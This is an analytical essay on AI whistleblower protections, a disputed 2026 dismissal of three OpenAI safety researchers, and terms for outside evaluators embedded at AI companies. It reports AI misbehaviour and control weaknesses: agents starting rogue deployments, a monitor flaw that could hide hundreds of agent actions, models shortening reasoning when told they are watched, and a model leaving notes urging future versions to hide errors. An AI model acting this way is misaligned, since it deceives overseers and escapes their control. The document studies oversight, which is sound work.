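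In California, SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a researcher has reasonable cause to believe that her company misled readers in this way by omitting a test result, she may report it to the attorney general or to a manager who can correct it. She does not have to be a covered employee, and she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. The company might reply that the test was faulty or the result too minor to mention, so a record of why she thought otherwise would be useful. SB 53 would not help her if the omitted test measured whether the model flatters users, because flattery is not among the risks it lists.

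As a covered employee, she could also use the anonymous channel, but perhaps only five people know about the result, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company to try to identify who made a report. If she is a contractor, neither California law protects her unless a court decides that she was in effect an employee.

An employee in London who reasonably believes that a research result tends to show a danger to health or safety can tell her employer, and section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes her contract's secrecy terms void for that purpose. She may also report deliberate concealment of such a danger. An omission that conceals no danger and breaks no legal duty would probably not qualify for protection, however misleading it was.

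In Paris, she would need to connect the omission to the AI Act, for instance by arguing that the company had failed to assess or reduce a serious risk as the act requires. Under the proposed American law, she could report the result itself if it revealed a substantial and specific danger, whether she was an employee or a contractor. The bill would not clearly protect a complaint only about the misleading report.

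The laws differ most when a staff member wants to tell a journalist. SB 53 does not explicitly protect her, even when the danger is imminent. British law can protect her, but only under its strictest conditions. The EU directive protects her if she has already reported to the authorities and they have failed to act, or if the danger to the public is imminent. Under all three, she is safest if she goes to her employer or an official first, but the public may then keep relying on a document she knows is incomplete.

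### Proving retaliation

A researcher who makes a protected report may still lose her job, and the company will usually give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her objections played no part in the decision. She denies the discrimination. The timing is suspicious but does not prove her case, and OpenAI owns the records that might prove it.

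SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win whistleblower retaliation cases. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If an employer dismissed a researcher for a minor breach of its rules a week after she reported to the attorney general, it would have to show that it dismisses other people for the same breach.

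Whistleblower law helps most with dismissal, which is easy to identify. A manager can also give a researcher less computing power, move her to a dull project or pass her over for promotion, and each of these decisions has many possible explanations. Courts cannot easily restore a good reference or an invitation to the next project. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google DeepMind feared retaliation and damage to their careers.

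A court can also issue a temporary order against the employer before it decides the case, and must consider whether refusing one would deter the employee's colleagues from speaking up. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. For alignment staff this may matter more than damages, because a researcher who wins her case after three years has missed several generations of models, possibly starting with the one whose fault she reported.

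## A disputed case: three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for their safety work. OpenAI has kept important facts secret, so the public record does not settle who is right.

### The three researchers

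Korbak was on OpenAI's safety team, and Balesni and Wang worked on alignment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led the work on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper that warned that developers could lose the ability to follow their models' reasoning. Wang and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were also authors.

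In the summer of 2026 Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the Wall Street Journal's later account, carried by Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, the executive in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property, and Korbak objected internally that METR would get too little access. Korbak also wrote, on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who was helping METR with the agents' logs.

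Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal along these lines, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

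Wang wanted AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and coined the word "pacing" for this, according to the researchers' letter as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She signed a petition asking the US government to bring about such a slowdown. She estimated that the 1,386 signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading AI companies. The other two were also outspoken. Thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

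### The dispute over Astra's design

The Information's report *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on 1 September, led to the leak investigation. It concerned recurrent depth, the design that reportedly lets Astra do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that such a model passes a list of thousands of numbers back to its earlier layers, and that nobody yet knows how to read them. Researchers call reasoning in this form neuralese.

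Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he too wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that the 2025 paper Pachocki co-wrote asked developers to measure and report changes in monitorability. Under the European Union's code of practice, such reports go to the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI's own tests support part of the researchers' concern. Astra sometimes wrote a much shorter chain of thought when OpenAI told it that the chain was being monitored, according to Financial Express. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all, so a monitor could have examined only the model's actions. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those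 of the next best model. At that ratio, if the other model solved 20 per cent of the tasks, Astra would solve about 68 per cent.

### The leak investigation and the dismissals

In the leak investigation that followed, OpenAI's security staff questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt told the Wall Street Journal that he was not the source and never shares confidential information with reporters.

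A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the same date for the dismissals. In its first statement OpenAI did not name the three, but said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

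The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company cited the way he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. Balesni says he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says she was told she had accessed an executive's email.

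### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and to its safety committees. They denied having been The Information's source. They also wrote that they had kept to the working norms of the time and had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They made three recommendations:

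1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it.
2. OpenAI should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models.
3. OpenAI should continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those outside the company.

They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That fear is reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell what they should avoid.

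OpenAI had evidently seen the letter before the public did, since a research leader told staff on 7 October that the company "strongly agreed" with its recommendations. On 9 October OpenAI published a note from its research leaders (printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They wrote that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They did not say what the breach was. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It signed the first of these contracts on 16 November.

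The two sides agree less about monitorability than this exchange suggests. The researchers wrote that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. OpenAI agreed only that preserving it requires an industry-wide commitment that includes OpenAI. The company could hold that view and still build a model that is harder to monitor while it waits for its rivals to commit. Thezvi adds that OpenAI would have endorsed all three recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, so only actions that require it to give something up would be convincing.

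### What has come out since

The Wall Street Journal later revealed the phone inspections and the disappearing messages. In its report, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

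In an interview on 23 October with Roose and Newton (2026), *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, Korbak and Balesni repeated their claim that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. On 10 November OpenAI published its study of what affects monitorability. Korbak and Pachocki were both listed as authors, with a note that Korbak had done the work while at the company. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish research that supported his general warning about architecture, though after he had left.

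The table compares the two sides' statements, mainly as Hindustan Times, KJZZ and Financial Express report them.

| Matter | What OpenAI says | What the researchers say | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were pretexts, and the real one was their safety work | Disputed |
| Contact with outside evaluators | The mishandling went beyond this work | It was part of their jobs and within the norms of the time | Contact agreed, propriety disputed |
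| Signal | The company had not approved it | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Use agreed, importance disputed |
| The executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave Wang the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Access agreed, its part in her dismissal unclear |
| Source of The Information's article | It investigated the leak but has not publicly named a source | They were not the source and never shared confidential information outside the company | Not public |
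| Further breach of trust | It was significant and went beyond the matters in the letter | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled | Not public |
| The letter's recommendations | It strongly agrees | They are waiting to see what OpenAI does | Agreed in general terms |

### Conflicting duties

Astra's architecture was both a trade secret and a safety matter, and Korbak's job included helping outside evaluators to understand OpenAI's models.

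Suppose an evaluator asks why a model's written reasoning jumps from a question straight to a plan. If the model worked out the steps in between by looping through its layers, an employee who says so reveals the design. If he says nothing, the evaluator may conclude that the model never considered those steps. He could say only that the written reasoning is incomplete, but a good evaluator will then ask how much is missing.

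Balesni's work carried a different risk. When an OpenAI employee urges the industry to avoid a design, outsiders may suspect that OpenAI is building it, even if he leaves out every technical detail. But Greenblatt had drafted his proposal before Balesni shared his, and people had discussed neuralese publicly for more than a year. OpenAI could hardly treat the general idea as its secret, though it could reasonably keep quiet about whether and how it used it.

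Permission to discuss a subject with someone also leaves open which channel to use. Balesni says he had authorisation to speak to Greenblatt, while OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, and both statements can be true. Disappearing messages protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also erase the record, so neither OpenAI nor the researchers could use the deleted messages to show whether the company's suspicion was correct.

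A written rule would have helped both sides. Anthropic's rule, for example, bars discussion of model architecture even with METR. Under a similar rule, Korbak might have been less useful to METR, but he would have known what he could say. He now wants companies to adopt clear rules for staff who deal with auditors.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over an alleged leak before. In April 2024, after an internal investigation, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, along with Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

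Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later, in an account relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers for comment, and that it contained nothing sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI protected its secrets poorly. He said the company told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

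In both cases, a researcher had taken a concern to the board and had shared a document with outsiders after, he says, making sure that it contained no secrets. OpenAI called the sharing a breach both times and denied that the concern had anything to do with the dismissal. But Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely, whereas Korbak and Balesni wanted it to be more open with outside experts. Korbak was also OpenAI's appointed contact for the people he talked to, and nobody has said that Aschenbrenner had such a role.

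Aschenbrenner also says that he received a specific explanation, while Korbak got no details. Thezvi suggests that the earlier case may have influenced the later one, because the explanation made OpenAI look worse once Aschenbrenner repeated it in public. If so, OpenAI may have learned to say less, and its silence in 2026 is only weak evidence that it had no explanation to give.

Two similar cases make retaliation somewhat more plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it has dismissed people for mishandling information when they had never raised a safety concern. If it has done so often, the company may simply be strict about leaks.

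### Three explanations

Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning about monitorability. The best evidence for retaliation concerns Wang. She says the only reason OpenAI gave her for her dismissal was her access to the email account, but the company later said it had no problem with the access itself. It may still object to how she used it, but it has not said so publicly. The lack of a written explanation also fits retaliation, since a vague accusation is hard to rebut.

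In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) stress the timing of the dismissals. OpenAI's president signed an accord on 29 September that committed the company to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, and two days later OpenAI dismissed its main contact with one. The article also lists attacks by OpenAI's agents that the company was slow to disclose. This is a good reason not to take OpenAI's word for what happened, but it is not evidence of what the three researchers did. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers to speak out, so they are not neutral.

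Other facts count against retaliation. OpenAI had tolerated the researchers' public criticism for months, and Balesni says senior people supported his work. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly endorsed David Robinson's criticism of the company after the dismissals. Dismissing three well-known safety researchers at once was also bound to attract attention from the press and lawmakers, so it was a poor way to silence them.

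The dismissals may have been justified. The leak was real, and a company is entitled to look for its source. If one of the researchers had given Astra's design to an outsider without permission, many employers would have dismissed him. OpenAI may also have legal or ethical reasons not to describe the further breach in public, as thezvi accepts. But an employee's privacy is no reason to withhold the explanation from that employee. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. In its note of 9 October, the company did not accuse any of them of being The Information's source, although that leak had started the investigation.

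OpenAI may have suddenly enforced an unclear rule. According to the letter, the company was still developing its internal policies while METR's investigation was under way. Conduct that managers had accepted in August, such as messaging an evaluator on Signal, could have looked very different in September to a security team searching for a leak. Balesni said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". However, OpenAI describes the policies as clear. It also says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing someone for misjudging an unclear rule.

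On the public evidence, an unclear rule is the most likely explanation for the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni. It does not explain Wang's, since her case concerned an email account and not evaluators. None of the published facts about that account seems serious enough to warrant dismissal. The explanations can also overlap, because an unclear rule gives managers more freedom to decide whose conduct counts as a breach, and they may be harder on people who have annoyed them. Proof of the alleged further breach could overturn this assessment.

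### Evidence that would decide between them

OpenAI's written policies from the summer of 2026 would show whether staff could have known that Signal was forbidden. If a policy clearly forbade it and Korbak had read that policy, his dismissal looks much more justified. If OpenAI wrote the policy in September, his dismissal looks like sudden enforcement. Any message authorising Balesni to speak to Greenblatt would show what he was allowed to share.

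How OpenAI treated other employees matters just as much. The investigators questioned more people than OpenAI is known to have dismissed, and some of the others may have used disappearing messages too. If people who had never criticised the company did the same things and kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence of retaliation.

Wang's account is the easiest to check. She says she asked for her access to be removed nearly a year earlier, and that she told the executive about the sensitive email within minutes. The support request and the message to the executive should both be dated. The mail server's logs may show whether she opened one email by mistake or, as she says OpenAI told her, used the account repeatedly.

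Messages among the executives who made the decision would be the best evidence of motive, and in a retaliation lawsuit a court could order OpenAI to produce them. The board's Safety and Security Committee could act sooner by asking an independent lawyer to examine the alleged further breach. The lawyer could report whether it happened, whether a written rule forbade it and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for the same thing, without revealing anything about Astra's design.

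## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute over the three dismissals, because the company holds the records. Disputes about a model's safety often end similarly, with the company calling the model safe, keeping the evidence confidential and asking the public to trust it. One remedy is to let a trusted outsider examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the developer, with access to its internal models, records or staff.

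A company that claims its training never rewarded a model for hiding mistakes could prove this publicly only by releasing its tasks and grading code, which rivals could copy. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that an independent party can read the sensitive material and report only whether the claim is true. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs. But detecting a scheming model also takes other skills, which one organisation can use at several companies, provided that outside review becomes normal practice rather than depending on a single willing developer.

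Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep test questions from the developer, or the test loses its value. This may be difficult for an evaluator who works on the company's computers.

### Terms that decide what an evaluator can find

Scope is the set of questions, models and periods that an evaluator may examine. A company can offer generous access within a scope so narrow that it excludes everything important. Duration matters because a test of an unfamiliar system often fails the first time, and an evaluator with only a week cannot redesign and rerun it. Access to models and records determines whether she can only question a finished model or can also compare saved versions, search its training data and read the alarms it set off.

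Besides access to records, an outside evaluator needs freedom to talk to staff, preferably without a manager in the room. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as which tests their colleagues distrust and which safeguard failed last month.

Redaction is the removal of confidential passages before publication. Unlike a veto, which lets a company suppress a finding, redaction may leave the finding in place but remove the evidence for it. Readers can still partly judge a redacted report if the evaluator is allowed to tell them that something is missing and whether her conclusions depended on it.

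An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the requirements for evaluators, which means they should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and tokens (free use of their models). In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in funding commitments, raised in six months. METR can therefore afford to refuse a bad agreement, but it still needs the owner's consent to study an unreleased model.

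### From finished models to internal risk reports

Outside testing began with models that were nearly ready for sale. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about safety. METR still tests models before their release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. METR says that some earlier agreements required it to submit its reports to the company for review and approval.

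This kind of testing has become less informative as models have improved. Apollo Research (2026) warns of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. A model that can also deceive might behave well for the evaluator and badly for customers. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

Anthropic began showing METR the reasoning behind its safety claims with the pilot sabotage report of 2025. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic was preparing changes to the text. METR (2026) published one review of the original report and another that took the planned changes into account, and recommended the first to readers. This prevented Anthropic from answering criticism by quietly correcting the report.

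In March 2026 METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. These were in the company's own software, so an outsider testing the finished model could not have found them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed how four companies used AI internally, rather than assessing one model before its launch. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with details of how they used and monitored AI and non-public information about the models' capabilities and the pace of progress.

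METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that left out the rest. No company had the right to approve the final text. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR mainly examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them very hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months. The July attack on Hugging Face came close to what METR had described, although OpenAI's staff had started those agents.

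METR was unusually frank about the weaknesses of this pilot. Any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing facts highly relevant. To stay on good terms with the companies, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings, but readers cannot use the report to work out which of the four companies is the most careful, which is one of the things a regulator or prospective employee would most like to know.

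### Two exercises at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that they initially had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

Each investigator would have had to read nearly 4,000 of the agents' messages and files a day to get through them all on site. They relied on AI assistants instead. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, wrote that the assistants' results were often wrong, overconfident or "really hard to understand", or left out key details. The investigators could describe many of the agents' actions in detail, but they could not rule out that their assistants had missed important behaviour.

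METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

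OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose, without its permission, whether it had done so. A company has good reason to hide the details of a security flaw until it has fixed it, but that does not explain why readers can't be told that something has been removed. METR and Redwood both said they expected more transparency in future.

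### Redactions in METR's study of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This came to roughly 140 working days of staff time, compared with at most 18 on OpenAI's premises for the Hugging Face investigation. At Anthropic, they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

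In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to tell readers about this removal, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

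The published evidence is weaker than the headline conclusion. Using Anthropic's version of a general index of model capabilities, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The published figures therefore support some acceleration, but readers have to trust METR's reading of unpublished evidence for much of the rest. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

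Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have given rivals "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a better reason to hide the techniques that sped up the work than to hide measurements of the speed, and outsiders cannot tell how many redactions hid techniques and how many hid measurements.

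METR's access nevertheless revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

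The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have tried to redact the evidence for this disagreement, but evidently allowed much of it to be published.

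### The agreements of October and November 2026

These exercises were temporary, and the companies negotiated the terms of each separately. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to a later Reuters report carried by NDTV.

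On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

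OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or internals of AI models. It gave each a separate task. Apollo is to send six researchers for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, which OpenAI and Apollo call subversion. OpenAI has reason to worry about this because, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

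The table compares the published terms.

| Arrangement | Task | Excluded matters and limits | Contact with employees | Internal messages | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Staff may share information as they would with alignment colleagues | Internal systems roughly as open as to Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto over findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
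| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and test monitoring | The first assessment covers one run, with agreed access and resources | Unclear | No access to Slack | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Test four claims about subversion | Only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Employees whom OpenAI authorises. Apollo can suggest others | No access to Slack | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
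| Transluce at OpenAI | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Only models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No access to Slack | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse model internals during training, and help to correct faults | "Deep access", without a detailed public definition | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience | No access to Slack | Publishes some findings as the work proceeds, after redaction |

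Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of OpenAI's assessors can read Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Von Arx also thinks only two of the four may really talk to employees.

Goodfire's role is more like a consultant's than an inspector's. Its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it adds little independent scrutiny.

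METR can examine only one run at OpenAI, but within it METR can set its own priorities, question saved versions of the model and search the records for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI on a further test of the company's monitoring. Choosing the largest run was sensible, because the habits behind the July attack developed during reinforcement learning. But a fault from pretraining or a smaller run could go unnoticed.

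Anthropic's terms are better for METR on almost every point in the table, with the ban on architecture as the main weakness. METR has not yet published an assessment under them. McCandlish says the study of research acceleration began well before the new arrangement and is separate from it, so the study's heavy redactions are not a test of the October terms. The redactions are still a reason for caution, because Anthropic counts details of computing power and training among the commercially sensitive information it cannot share publicly, and METR's next report could hardly avoid both subjects. How much METR can publish will depend on how strictly Anthropic interprets the phrase "narrowly defined".

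### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". The phrase is less clear than it sounds, because OpenAI also restricts what its own employees can see. In October METR proposed a fairer standard, that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

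Parts of OpenAI's agreements may come close to this standard. Apollo, for example, will receive unreleased models, training data, records of attempts to correct the models, and the behaviour that monitors flagged. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that matter most for judging important safety claims.

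The critics object mainly to the restrictions on conversation. An employee studying subversion could read colleagues' discussions on Slack and ask anyone on her team a question, but Apollo's researchers can do neither without OpenAI's involvement. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the researchers, they must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx argues that interviews show evaluators their blind spots, because employees "tell you what you're missing". Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams.

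Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He is in dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal, but he knows from working with METR what evaluators ask for. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he too thinks they fall short of the pledge.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can obtain official statements about what they learn informally. OpenAI describes the agreements as the first phase of a longer programme. The agreements also support its commitment under the White House Accord to accept "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

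The risk of leaks is a serious reason for restrictions, and evaluators who work with several rival companies increase it. METR (2026) counts both of its security incidents that year as near misses, and in one it had accidentally left an access point exposed. But this risk better justifies keeping evaluators on company computers, as OpenAI did in the summer, than limiting which employees they may talk to.

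OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far, though it may meet the accord, which asks for less. Altman made the promise without industry standards in place, and Anthropic agreed to broader terms a month before OpenAI signed its own, so the lack of standards does not excuse the shortfall. OpenAI calls this a first step, and that description will look justified if later phases open Slack and remove the approved list.

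### A failed safeguard under Apollo's terms

Suppose the monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents stopped recording for nine days during the period Apollo is studying, and an engineer mentions this to an Apollo researcher over lunch. The failure is relevant because one of Apollo's four tasks is to test whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and the lack of alerts during those nine days is poor evidence that none did.

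If OpenAI has not authorised the engineer to talk to Apollo, the researcher must bring in OpenAI before asking which monitor failed, who knew about it or why nobody repaired it. The engineer may then decide to say no more, especially after the October dismissals. California's SB 53 would probably not protect her if she told Apollo, because it covers only reports to certain recipients and Apollo is not one of them. She could still report the failure to her manager, or to the state's attorney general if it was serious enough.

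If she is on the list, Apollo can question her properly, but it cannot publish the failure based only on her account. It has to establish the facts independently or obtain a formal attestation from OpenAI confirming them.

Apollo could establish the facts independently by asking for the monitor's logs and looking for the gap. This works if the agreed scope covers those models and dates and if OpenAI supplies the logs. OpenAI may refuse for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. If Apollo finds the gap, it can report the failure as its own discovery without relying on the engineer.

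If the logs are unavailable, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the failure, the report can include it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but presumably could not repeat what the engineer said. Readers might learn only that Apollo could not confirm continuous monitoring and that OpenAI would not attest to it. An expert would find that suspicious, but most people would not guess that the monitor had been off for nine days.

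OpenAI can also request redactions before publication. It might ask Apollo to remove the monitor's name or the cause of the failure, since these details could help an attacker or another model. It cannot ask Apollo to leave out the failure just because it is embarrassing. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions, so a redacted report could still state that monitoring had failed and that this weakened the evidence against subversion.

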